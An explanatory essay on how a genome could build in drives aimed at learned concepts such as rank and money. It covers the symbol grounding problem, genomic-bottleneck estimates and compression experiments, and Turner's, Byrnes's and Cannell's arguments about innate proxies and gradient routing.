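# How a genome could build in drives aimed at learned concepts such as rank or wealth

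## Innate drives and concepts that have to be learned

An innate drive is a motivation that arises from circuitry the genome specifies, rather than one learned as a means to something else. Hunger and the liking for sweet things are examples. The liking for sweet things is fairly easy to explain, because sugar acts on the body at a known place. The genome specifies a sugar receptor on the tongue and nerves that run from the tongue to the brainstem. Mice without the receptor cannot taste sweetness. Mice are attracted to whatever excites their sweet-sensing cells. When geneticists put a modified opioid receptor into those cells, the mice became strongly attracted to a synthetic opiate.

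No sensory receptor detects rank. A person can gain it through a promotion, a seat at the right table or a good reputation on a web forum, and these have no sight, sound or taste in common. Money is similar, since a coin, a cowrie shell and a figure in a banking app share no physical feature. Each person has to learn what counts as rank and what counts as money where they live, yet people want both, often badly. Neuroscientists and psychologists have not yet settled how inherited circuitry could aim a motivation at something the brain still has to learn. Some AI researchers study the question because they face a similar difficulty with machines.

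### Reward, learning and the world model

A reward signal is an internal signal that makes the thoughts and actions just before it more likely to recur. When a hungry toddler bites into a biscuit, the signal fires, and whatever the toddler did to get the biscuit becomes a little more likely next time. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by this signal, without anyone telling the learner which action is right. The toddler may try crying, then pointing, and finally settle on dragging a chair to the counter.

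Engineers train machines in the same way. The chess program AlphaZero receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and all of its strategy comes from that rule (Chen and Macosko, 2026, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*). The rule is easy to write because checkmate, unlike being respected, has an exact definition on the board.

Reward differs from value, which is the learner's estimate of future reward. For example, someone who has eaten at a bakery will turn towards its smell, even though the smell itself provides no food.

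A world model is all the learned concepts and predictions that a brain uses to understand its situation and to plan. For example, a commuter who hears that a bridge has closed can picture the queue on the other road and leave early, even if they have never sat in that queue. "Bridge" and "queue" are learned concepts, meaning patterns that the commuter's brain came to represent through experience.

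Innate drives set the direction of all this learning. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, describes how this seems to work for hunger. A distinct group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, slowing growth, lowering fertility, and dulling pain. People have to learn what a restaurant is, but not that eating is good when they are hungry.

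### Which parts of the brain learn

On a common view, the cortex (the brain's wrinkled outer layer), the striatum (a deeper structure that helps to select actions), the hippocampus and the cerebellum get most of their content from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem get most of theirs from the genes. Byrnes calls the first group the learning subsystem and the second the steering subsystem, and Chen and Macosko use the same names. The strong form of the view, the hypothesis of learning from scratch, is that a region such as the cortex starts with no usable content.

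Chen and Macosko base their case on recent atlases of the cell types in the mouse brain. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum largely repeat the same cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised ones. They reason that a general-purpose learner needs many copies of a few parts, whereas each innate reflex or drive needs its own circuitry. Even swallowing requires a circuit that activates dozens of head muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing. This evidence is indirect, because a count of cell types cannot rule out that some concept in the cortex is innate.

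Stimulation experiments are more relevant to motivation. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can produce thirst, itch, nausea or what appears to be the experience of social isolation. Chen and Macosko also cite case reports of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. So activity deep in the brain can trigger a social feeling, but the reports don't show what normally triggers one.

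Not everyone accepts this division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes a long dispute with connectionism at one end and massive modularity at the other. Connectionism models the mind as networks that learn from experience. Massive modularity is the thesis that the mind consists of many task-specific systems, each typically with innate concepts for its own subject. The steering regions are also not entirely fixed. Chen and Macosko note that the strength of innate drives changes with puberty, body fat and an animal's dominance. They also list both social approval and calorie-dense food as things humans innately seek, which raises the question of how a cell in the hypothalamus could detect approval.

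### The grounding problem

Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it seems to imply that she thinks the listener is stupid. If an innate drive to be liked or admired causes the sting, then an innate circuit must have received an input that means, roughly, "I am not respected". Activity in the listener's cortex represents Rita, her remark and what it implies, but that activity is spread over a huge number of cells, and nothing marks what each cell represents. The cells acquired their meanings through the listener's own experience, and different cells would represent the same things in someone else's brain. The genome therefore cannot specify which cells to connect to the circuit, because nothing distinguishes them from their neighbours when the circuit forms. Byrnes guesses that the finished world model takes up several gigabytes, which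 is more than the whole human genome holds.

Learning does little to explain how an innate drive becomes connected to a concept such as being respected. To learn the connection, the brain would need a signal for when it had the right answer, and a signal that came on whenever the person was respected is exactly what is missing.

The innate part of the brain has its own senses. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine Asterisk, describes the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the midbrain that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Such a system can detect a face, but not that it belongs to a scientist whose good opinion matters. In Marblestone's example, a researcher feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires, although the circuitry that generates the shame has no representation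 of "scientist" or "colleague".

The grounding problem is how to connect fixed innate circuitry to the right learned concepts when those concepts have no labels and no predictable location. Byrnes and Marblestone both call it a symbol grounding problem, a phrase from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who meant something different by it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that manipulates them. He compared a purely symbolic mind to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to the senses through detectors that pick out distinguishing features, such as those that separate a horse from a mule.

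In Byrnes's version, the concepts are already tied to sensory input because the cortex built them from it. Rita's listener, for example, already knows what an insult is. We still need to explain how the concept gets connected to the drive. Harnad touched on why this is hard when he wrote that some feature detectors may be innate, but "evolution could hardly anticipate all of the categories we may ever need", so most must come from experience.

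### Prestige and dominance

Rank takes at least two forms, which make different demands on an innate circuit. Prestige is rank that others grant out of admiration, and dominance is rank that someone takes by force or threat. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, trace prestige to the advantages of learning from other people. Natural selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful person to copy and who ingratiated themselves with that person to stay close and copy better. Dominance has a separate source in aggression and intimidation. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, argue that it matters in human groups as well as in those of other animals. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, treat the two as distinct routes to status in rural Colombia. The economist Robin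 Hanson is less sure that they are so distinct, and his essay *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance* argues that prestige is dominance enforced by a mob.

Dominance seems easier than prestige to tie to sensory cues. A blow hurts and a shout is loud, so an innate circuit could detect at least the raw forms of a threat. Prestige lies largely in other people's opinions, which a person can perceive only through signs whose meaning varies from one society to the next.

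### Four candidate answers

The genome might specify the concept directly. *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) argues for this from evolutionary psychology. It starts from David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". The senses do not detect value. The same man is one woman's husband and another's father, and nothing in his appearance could teach a neutral learner which of them should find him attractive. The brain must therefore supply its own values. But a value affects behaviour only if something specifies what it applies to. A preference for avoiding snakes requires a part of the brain that picks out snakes, and this part is already a rough concept of a snake. On this argument, evolved motives require evolved concepts. *The Co-Evolution of Concepts and Motivation* (Delton and Sell, 2014) applies the same reasoning to cooperation and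 conflict and sums it up as "no motivation without representation".

The argument from Hume establishes that some values must be innate, which hardly anyone denies, since a liking for sugar is one. It doesn't establish that rank is among them. Tooby and colleagues count a preference for approval over disapproval as innate, but they grant that the real debate is over how large the innate core has to be. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that concepts like rank are entirely inaccessible to the genome.

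A more modest proposal is that the genome specifies an innate proxy, a simple signal that hardwired circuitry can detect and that usually accompanied what evolution favoured. The proxy for a face could be two dark blobs above a third, and the proxy for approval might be a smile or a warm tone of voice. A learning circuit then learns which concepts tend to come just before the proxy, and in time those concepts trigger the drive by themselves. Byrnes sketches a circuit of this kind for goslings, in which a crude visual detector teaches the bird to recognise its mother. For the wish to be liked, he relies on a different signal, a brief and involuntary echo of what another person seems to feel. Marblestone uses laughter to illustrate how an innate trigger can come to cover learned concepts. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with safety, and adults laugh at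 jokes that the genome could not have specified in advance. Tooby and colleagues allow for something similar, suggesting that a single physical cue might be enough to sort males from females for sexual attraction and that the rich adult concepts could develop around it. Their argument from Hume therefore supports innate proxies about as well as it supports innate concepts.

There may also be no innate drive for rank or money. Both may be conditioned reinforcers, which are things that have become rewarding because they reliably led to another reward, as a token that buys food does. Money fits this description very well, and rank fits it fairly well, since people of high rank tend to get more help and better food. Tooby and colleagues complain that psychologists reach for this explanation too readily, without working out how a given motive derives from others, and from which. They also say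 it seems to fail for children in American cities, who often fear snakes and the dark but seldom come to fear cars, stoves or stairs, all of which injure children.

Lastly, people might pursue rank and money purely as means, as they do walking. Tooby and colleagues see no need for a separate drive to walk, because walking gets people to other things they want. Psychologists draw a related distinction between behaviour aimed at an outside reward, such as a high grade or a well-paid job, and behaviour done for its own sake. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this distinction to machines. A conditioned reinforcer still gives pleasure when the person knows that nothing further will follow, whereas a mere means gives none.

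Byrnes gives an example that counts against the view that people want approval only as a means to other goals. He would be much happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same of an obscure bureaucrat, even if the bureaucrat could do more to advance his goals. This is one man's introspection, though it will probably strike most people as familiar. It also doesn't rule out other explanations, such as conditioning. If the approval of admired people has led to good things throughout someone's life, that approval could have become rewarding by conditioning alone.

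### A person with more money than they can spend

If money is only a means to her, a founder who has sold her company for more than she could ever spend should lose interest in making more. A loss that still left her with more than she could spend should not trouble her either. She may want more for her children or for a charity, but then she should care about what happens to them, not about the total.

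If money is a conditioned reinforcer, a good year for a rich investor will still lift her mood, because gains were long paired with things she needed. The effect should weaken as further gains buy her nothing new. It should also depend on her history, and be weaker in an heir who never went without. The prediction that it will weaken is less firm, because her money still pays for her dinner every night, which may maintain the association.

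If innate proxies (say, admiring faces and deferential voices) lie behind her wish for wealth, her interest should follow whatever brings them. She should care most about wealth that other people know of and about her place among the rich, and a secret windfall should please her less than a public one. Even this is not a clean test, because once the link has formed, merely imagining other people's reactions may be enough to trigger the drive.

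Under direct specification, the innate concept could hardly be money itself, because coins are less than three thousand years old. It would have to be rank, or resources in general, and she would have learned that money counts as an instance. Her wish for more should then persist whatever her upbringing and whether or not anyone reacts. Mixed cases are also possible, in which money is a conditioned reinforcer and the drive for rank relies on proxies.

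A drive for rank could come with an innate concept of rank, or it could be linked to a learned concept through proxies, which are cues that usually accompany rank. The two kinds of drive would look nearly alike in an adult who had a normal childhood. They should differ early in life, when an experimenter can separate a proxy from the thing it usually accompanies, because a drive that depends on proxies should then attach to the wrong object.

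## How much a genome can specify: counts and compression experiments

To specify the concept of rank directly, the genome would have to specify at least some of the wiring that represents rank in the brain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) compared the size of the human genome with the number of connections in a human brain. The genome is far too small to list every connection, so whatever is innate must be inherited in compressed form. Zador called this constraint the genomic bottleneck.

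### Counting the connections

DNA has four letters, so each base pair can hold two bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, so it can hold about 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Zador compares this to about an hour of streaming video.

A full list of the connections in a human cortex would need much more room. Suppose that the cortex has 10 billion neurons, each with its own number, and that the list gives the numbers of all the neurons that each one connects to. Picking out one neuron from 10 billion takes about 33 bits. If each neuron connects to 1,000 others, which is a low estimate, the sum is:

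10¹⁰ neurons × 10³ connections × 33 bits ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ bits

That is about 50,000 times what the genome can hold. With 10,000 connections per neuron it would be 500,000 times.

By the same calculation, the genome of *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a full list of the worm's neural connections. This tiny roundworm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons). Picking out one neuron from 302 takes just over 8 bits, so listing the target of every synapse takes about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits, which is more than 3,000 times what the list needs. The human genome is only about 30 times as large as the worm's, but the human cortex has over 30 million times as many neurons as the worm.

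### Why published figures for the gap differ

Published estimates of how far the human genome falls short of specifying the brain range from about 17,000-fold to a million-fold. The lowest comes from *Lost in translation* (Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak, 2019), which compares a genome of 6 billion bits with a brain of 10¹⁴ bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the shortfall for the cortex at 100,000-fold to a million-fold. Zador gives at least a million-fold for the whole brain, though his own numbers come to slightly over 600,000-fold.

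Part of the difference lies in which neurons they count. Zador uses a figure of 100 billion for the whole brain, and Shuvaev and colleagues use 10 billion for the cortex. Neither number is exact. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists average cortex counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion from three studies. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the whole-brain count could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because doubling the number of neurons only roughly doubles the length of the list.

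The number of bits per synapse matters more. Zador allows 37, enough to pick out one target from 100 billion neurons. Nachev and colleagues use a common estimate of one bit, enough to record whether a synapse is on or off but not where it leads. They call this implausibly low, and use it to show that even a very cautious estimate leaves a huge gap. Recording the strength of each connection would add a few bits. Zador leaves strength out, partly because synapses are so noisy that a precise value may not mean much.

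The capacity of the genome is also uncertain, because much human DNA may do nothing. The ENCODE consortium, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the genome, assigned a possible function to more than 80% of it. But ENCODE looked for biochemical activity, which does not show that the organism benefits, as *Evidence for widespread existence of functional novel and non-canonical human transcripts* points out. Comparisons between species give much lower figures. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports an estimate that natural selection has preserved at least 11.6% of the human genome, or 332 million base pairs, over mammalian evolution. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used variation among living people to estimate that mutations are harmful in about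 7–9% of the DNA that does not code for proteins. Ponting's 332 million base pairs hold about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, and this has to cover the liver and the skin as well as the brain. On that figure the shortfall is about ten times as large.

The gap for the cortex remains whichever of these numbers is used, and even a much bigger genome would not close it. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but a human with that much DNA would still fall short by a factor of more than 1,000. Zador suggests that a small genome may even be an advantage, since the short rules that fit into it are more likely to work in new situations.

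### Wiring rules and molecular tags

A short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, although Zador says a brain wired like that would probably not be very interesting. Even the worm's genome, which has room to list every connection, seems to use rules instead. If a worm's neuron ends up in slightly unusual surroundings, it forms different synapses, which would be odd if the genome specified each synapse separately. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* found that combinations of a few genes could predict with good accuracy which neighbouring neurons connect.

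Such rules need some way to tell neurons apart. In the 1960s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed that neurons carry chemical "identification tags", and biologists have since found many proteins on the surface of neurons that attract or repel particular partners. Combinations of ten tags, each either present or absent, can distinguish 1,024 kinds of cell, and 34 tags could give every neuron in a cortex of 10 billion a unique label. Development still has to put the right tags on the right cells. *Constructive connectomics* describes one way this could happen without a list of which cell gets which tags. As cells divide, related cells end up near each other with similar patterns of active genes, and the resulting gradients can guide growing nerve fibres across the brain.

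Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, showed that changing a few surface proteins, which act as tags, can redirect a neuron's connections. A fruit fly has about 50 types of smell receptor neuron, each of which connects to its own type of relay neuron in the brain. One receptor type detects a male pheromone that normally stops males from courting other males. Lyu and colleagues changed the levels of five surface proteins in this type alone, so that it was repelled more by its usual partner and less by a different relay neuron that promotes courtship. Nearly all its fibres switched to the new partner. Changing one protein at a time had only minor effects.

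The switch also changed the flies' behavior. The new relay neurons responded to the male pheromone, and the rewired males courted normal males significantly more often than the normal males courted them. The rewired males courted virgin females, which do not carry the pheromone, about as much as other males did. Groups of five rewired males sometimes formed a chain in which each fly courted the one in front.

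Here, a few gene products determined what an innate drive was aimed at. Smell is a favourable case, though, because each smell receptor neuron, like the sweet receptor on the tongue, has its identity before the animal has smelled anything, and a tag can mark that identity. Duan, Okuwa and colleagues (2026) found that each class of these fly neurons has its own combination of proteins from two further families (*Beat- and Side-family cell-surface molecules are expressed combinatorially in the partner neurons*).

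### Compressing a trained network

Rules and tags can build a grid or connect a smell to a relay neuron. It is less obvious that they could build a network that does something complicated, such as recognising a written digit, before any practice. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with two artificial neural networks. The larger one does the task. The smaller, "genomic" network takes the tags of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the whole larger network.

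For handwritten digits, the larger network had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths), and each of its neurons had a tag of ten binary digits. The researchers repeated the following cycle 500 times:

1. Train the larger network briefly on images of digits.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as well as it can.
3. Use the genomic network to generate a new larger network, and start again from that.

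The genomic network was too small to memorise every connection, so it had to capture regularities in them. With 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, it generated a network that classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training reaches about 98%. With only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, the generated network still classified 79% correctly. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so the result depended on the pattern of connections and not just on the overall distribution of strengths.

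The method also worked on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of cats, cars, aeroplanes and so on. With 92-fold compression, a nine-layer network classified 76% of the photographs correctly before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained one. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression. The main result for a simulated cheetah learning to run used only 4.9-fold compression, on a network that had only about 6,000 parameters before it was compressed.

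The genomic network stored mostly task-specific information. A network that started with an innate ability to recognize digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to house numbers worked better, but the benefit came from the early layers, which pick up general features of images. When the researchers carried over only the last two layers, learning was again slower than from a random start. Innate wiring also did not change how fast networks learned the original task. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level of performance and then improved along the same curve as the others.

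The clothing result matters for concepts like money. Digits stayed the same through all 500 cycles, which gave the genomic network something constant to capture. Unlike a banking app, a face would have been equally constant over human evolution. The experiment also made the task easier than it is in an animal. The researchers decided in advance which output neuron stood for a seven, so the connections for "seven" always led to the same place. What each network learned also fed directly into the genome of the next, which does not happen in animals, as Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge.

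The researchers also assigned the tags themselves and did not count them as part of the compressed genome. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) built a similar model but counted the parameters needed to specify the tags. Each neuron's tag is its set of active genes, and a table of how the genes interact determines the connections. The wiring is W = XOXᵀ, where X records which genes each neuron uses and O is the table of interactions. When the model had to store X separately for every neuron, it needed about half the parameters of the original simple network to get over 80% of digits right. When a neuron's position determined its genes, as it would if gene activity followed gradients across the tissue, the model needed fewer than 2%. On a larger network, this version exceeded 80% accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression. Barabási and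 colleagues compare this with the 79% that Shuvaev's group had reached at 1,038-fold compression.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops that let activity persist as a short-term memory. In one task, the network received a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the most recent digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers built the network from copies of a single module of 20 to 80 neurons and added a copy each time the task became harder. The number of parameters grew with every added module when they trained the links between modules directly, but stayed almost constant when a small genomic network generated those links.

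The generated links were so repetitive that two to six basic patterns could reconstruct them with 90% fidelity, while directly trained links needed more than 25. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better. But the network's output connections still had to be trained, so these results are evidence about how compactly a genome could describe wiring, not about skill at birth.

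These experiments complicate the counting argument, which rules out a genome that lists the connections of the cortex one by one, but not one that encodes a short rule for generating them, however large the network. Compression of a few thousand-fold is well short of 50,000-fold, but in Shuvaev's scheme the minimum size of the genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further. Nachev and colleagues infer from the gap that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ from one person to the next. That follows only for wiring that no short rule can generate, which would include most of what a person learns about their own colleagues and town.

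### A budget for one innate circuit

Small circuits, by contrast, take up very little of the genome, even as a plain list of connections. Suppose a crude detector for a simple cue, such as the rough layout of a face, needs a thousand connections, and the genome specifies each by the cell types it runs from and to. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* divides the cells of the mouse brain into 5,322 types. Specifying one type takes about 12.4 bits, so a connection takes 24.8 bits and the whole detector about 25,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes. That is 0.0004% of the human genome, or 0.004% of the part that natural selection has preserved. One per cent of the preserved part could hold more than 200 such detectors.

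This is only an illustration, since no genome stores circuits as lists of addresses. The estimate assumes that the cell types already exist, and it leaves out the genes for the proteins that join them, although many circuits can share those. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes how the same stretch of DNA can have different effects in different cells, depending on what else is active there. So there may be no exact number of bits that belongs to one circuit. But even if one detector needed a hundred times as many bits as estimated, it would still take up less than half a per cent of the preserved part.

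Animals do inherit fairly complex behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and layout, and Zador notes that young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Lack of room in the genome is therefore a poor reason to doubt that people have an innate circuit for shame or pride. But having enough room doesn't solve the grounding problem, because a rule that connects one cell type to another applies equally to all cells of each type, whatever they come to represent.

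Zador's example of the rat hippocampus shows the difficulty on a small scale. The hippocampus contains place cells, which become active when the rat is in particular places. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but rats learn which place each cell represents and form new assignments in each new environment. The genome could connect a drive to place cells in general, but not to whichever cell will represent the spot where a particular rat finds food.

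## The argument that learned concepts are out of the genome's reach

A genome may have room for hundreds of innate circuits, but Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that it cannot connect them to learned concepts. If he is right, nobody is born with a circuit that triggers fear at the thought of death or envy at a rival's higher status.

### Turner's argument

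The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An innate circuit can detect a thought only if the genome can settle in advance which cells will represent that thought, and how.
2. Concepts such as death, family and status belong to the world model, which each person learns. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts with random connections.
3. Learned concepts therefore end up in places and forms that differ from one person to the next. Even the broad area that processes language varies.
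4. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about death and stays inactive otherwise. Nor can it specify one for thoughts of family or of someone's higher status.

Turner applies the conclusion to many other thoughts, including thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, being scammed, and having already spent money on a failing project. People react to these thoughts in fairly predictable ways. He infers that the reactions must develop from simpler innate parts, such as the brain's overall layout, its learning rules and some basic reward circuitry.

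He makes an exception for the senses. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so the genome could wire them to a cute-face detector that triggers a reward signal.

Turner accepts that genes help build the whole adult brain, including its concepts. He compares the genome to engineers who choose an AI's training method and data. Their choices indirectly determine everything in the trained network. But before training, they could not have written a program that finds the network's concept of a tree and counts how many trees the AI believes there are.

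The argument doesn't need the second premise in full. Turner notes that concepts could be out of the genome's reach even if the cortex does not learn everything from scratch, as long as their locations remain unpredictable. The first premise is easier to challenge, because it assumes that a circuit must have its target's location from the start. The argument would not apply to a circuit that could find its target later, and most of Turner's critics propose some way for a circuit to do this.

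### Three possibilities and Turner's odds

Turner concludes that at least one of the following must be true:

- The genome solved the problem, and AI designers can solve it too.
- The genome solved it in a way that designers cannot copy.
- The genome did not solve it, and cannot directly address most of the thoughts that matter to people.

He thinks the third is the most likely. Evolution could not plan ahead as designers can, but it had the advantage of trying a huge number of genomes. So he allows some chance that it found a way, and he has revised that chance three times.

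| When | Turner's odds | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original essay, 2022 | Under 4% | |
| Soon afterwards | About 8% | A conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo |
| 29 August 2022 | 3% | Arguments about instinct from the 1950s |
| 21 October 2024 | 30% | A new method of training neural networks, called gradient routing |

The first figure was the odds of a circuit that detects whether someone is thinking about other people. The second was for a slightly different claim, that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought.

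The evidence for the cut to 3% is thin. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, described chicks' pecking as innate, but his critic Daniel Lehrman cited research tracing it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Turner took this as a case of behaviour that looks hardwired but isn't. But conditions inside eggs vary little, so a chick that practises in the egg will hatch with a working pecking circuit almost as reliably as if its genes had specified every connection. Pecking also doesn't require a concept anything like status.

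### Do concepts settle in predictable places?

Turner considers an objection to his third premise. Edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex. Shape detectors may then form at a reliable position relative to the edge detectors, and the concept of a person may form at a reliable position relative to the shape detectors. If so, the genome could connect a drive to the position where that concept forms, and the drive would respond to thoughts about people.

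One commenter on the essay extended the idea. The cells that respond to something hot touching the elbow are in a predictable place. If related concepts always settled at similar distances from one another, the positions of simple concepts, such as heat on the elbow, would determine the positions of all the rest.

Turner's counterexample is people who are blind from birth. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should lie in a very different position relative to their other concepts. A circuit connected to the usual position would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces. Since they do care about other people, Turner infers that such a circuit either contributes little to this concern or doesn't exist.

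Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, describes the same flexibility, although he disagrees with Turner about much else. He writes that when the brain regions that normally process vision receive no visual input, they can develop into an echolocation system with very different connections.

Turner calls the counterexample decisive, which seems too strong. The counterexample shows that a drive found in both blind and sighted people cannot depend entirely on a position that vision determines. But it relies on evidence about what different brain areas do, not about where a blind person's concept of a person is located. The commenter made much the same point. A blind child hears and touches people all day, and could use those senses to form the concept in roughly the usual place. The drive might also have several inputs, so losing one would make little difference.

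Precision is a more serious difficulty for the objection. Byrnes grants that most people may represent death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to within a millimetre, but he doubts that they use the same neurons. The human cortex has roughly 10 billion neurons in about half a litre, so a cubic millimetre holds about 20,000. A nerve fibre that reached the right millimetre would probably pick up a mixture of many concepts. That might be enough to detect a broad category such as people or food, but hardly the thought that one particular colleague now ranks above another.

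### Choosing a location before training

Turner raised his odds to 30% because gradient routing, a method he helped develop, lets a trainer decide before training starts roughly where a network will store a concept. A network learns by adjusting its connection strengths after each prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) limited these adjustments to one part of the network for chosen examples.

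The researchers tested this on a language model with 303 million parameters as it learned to predict the next word in web text. Each layer of such a model reads a shared list of numbers and adds to it. Normally no single number on the list has a clear meaning. Whenever the next word was "California", the researchers let the model learn only through the first number on the list, in 13 of its 20 layers.

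After training, "California" was the word most closely associated with that number. Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were also near the top, although the researchers had given those words no special treatment. When they increased this one number, the model wrote text related to California.

So a network can learn a concept at a location chosen in advance, and related concepts may end up there too. But the researchers had to identify the word "California" each time it came up. A genome using this method would need an innate circuit to recognise instances of a concept as they occurred, which brings back the grounding problem.

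However, the circuit would not have to catch every instance. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each model for Spanish. Spanish stories that nobody had labelled still changed mainly the reserved part. As model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a detector that missed some of the unwanted behaviour, and still confined that behaviour to chosen parameters.

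These results make it more plausible that a crude innate detector could determine where a concept forms. None of them come from brains, though, and Turner says it isn't clear whether the genome can or does direct learning to particular areas of the cortex in this way.

### Cannell's proxy matching

Cannell rejects the first premise. He thinks a fixed circuit can do without its target's address because it can find the target later, by what is active at the same time. He calls this correlation-guided proxy matching. For a young bird and its mother, it would work as follows:

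1. An old part of the brain contains an innate proxy, such as a circuit that responds to any large moving thing that stays nearby.
2. A newer part of the brain learns its own concepts from experience, and one of these represents the mother.
3. During a sensitive period, the proxy and the mother concept are often active together, and this correlation allows the old circuit to connect to the concept.
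4. The learned concept then replaces the proxy. It keeps improving with experience, so the bird comes to follow its own mother and ignores other large moving things.

The proxy can be much simpler than the concept. It only has to fit the right concept better than it fits any other the young brain has formed by then, which is easy if the mother is the only large thing that moves around the nest. But in an unusual environment the proxy can match the wrong concept, as when a young bird imprints on a human. Cannell also thinks the theory explains why people have a second, older set of sensory circuits even though they rely mostly on the cortex to see and hear.

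Turner replied that imprinting is not evidence against his argument. A large moving shape is a sensory cue, and he had said from the start that the genome can use those. He asked what could serve as a proxy for something more abstract, such as the thought that someone is cheating you, and wrote that he got stuck whenever he tried to think of one. Another commenter guessed that rough proxies exist for about half of the thoughts on Turner's list, including those about power, family and status, but didn't describe any.

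Cannell came closest, with a proposal about jealousy in which attraction first fixes a person's attention on someone in particular. Innate circuits also respond to signs of interest, such as gaze, smiles, laughter and touch. When the desired person directs these signs at somebody else, the combination could pick out the learned concept "the person I want is attracted to another".

This is a reasonable guess about jealousy, but it doesn't explain why a customer might be furious to discover from an invoice that a builder has padded the bill. An invoice has no smile or tone of voice for the customer to react to. A defender of proxies would have to start the explanation much earlier, perhaps with a toddler whose brother grabs her biscuit and grins. The concept she learns from such episodes might later expand to cover padded bills. Nobody in the exchange worked this out in detail.

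Part of the disagreement is about what a proxy does once it becomes active. In Cannell's account, it connects to a concept. In an alternative closer to Turner's view, it could just trigger a reward signal, and trial and error would then build up whatever concepts helped to get more reward, so no circuit would need to find a concept. The two accounts make different predictions about what happens if the proxy never becomes active again. A concept already connected to the drive should stay attractive, whereas a habit that depends on reward should fade.

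### Wealth and status without a proxy

Cannell does not use proxy matching to explain why people want status and wealth. He explains both mainly by empowerment, a general drive to have more influence over what happens next. In the usual definition, empowerment is the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions and what they later observe:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action fully determines its outcome, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can bring about two outcomes has 1 bit of empowerment, and someone who can bring about 1,024 has 10 bits.

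Money and high rank usually give people more options, and death removes them all. A brain that sought empowerment would therefore come to want money and rank and to avoid death, without an innate circuit for any of them. It could calculate empowerment from whatever world model it had learned, so it would not matter where in that model each concept was located. This would avoid the grounding problem, although Cannell admits that efficient ways to calculate empowerment are complicated.

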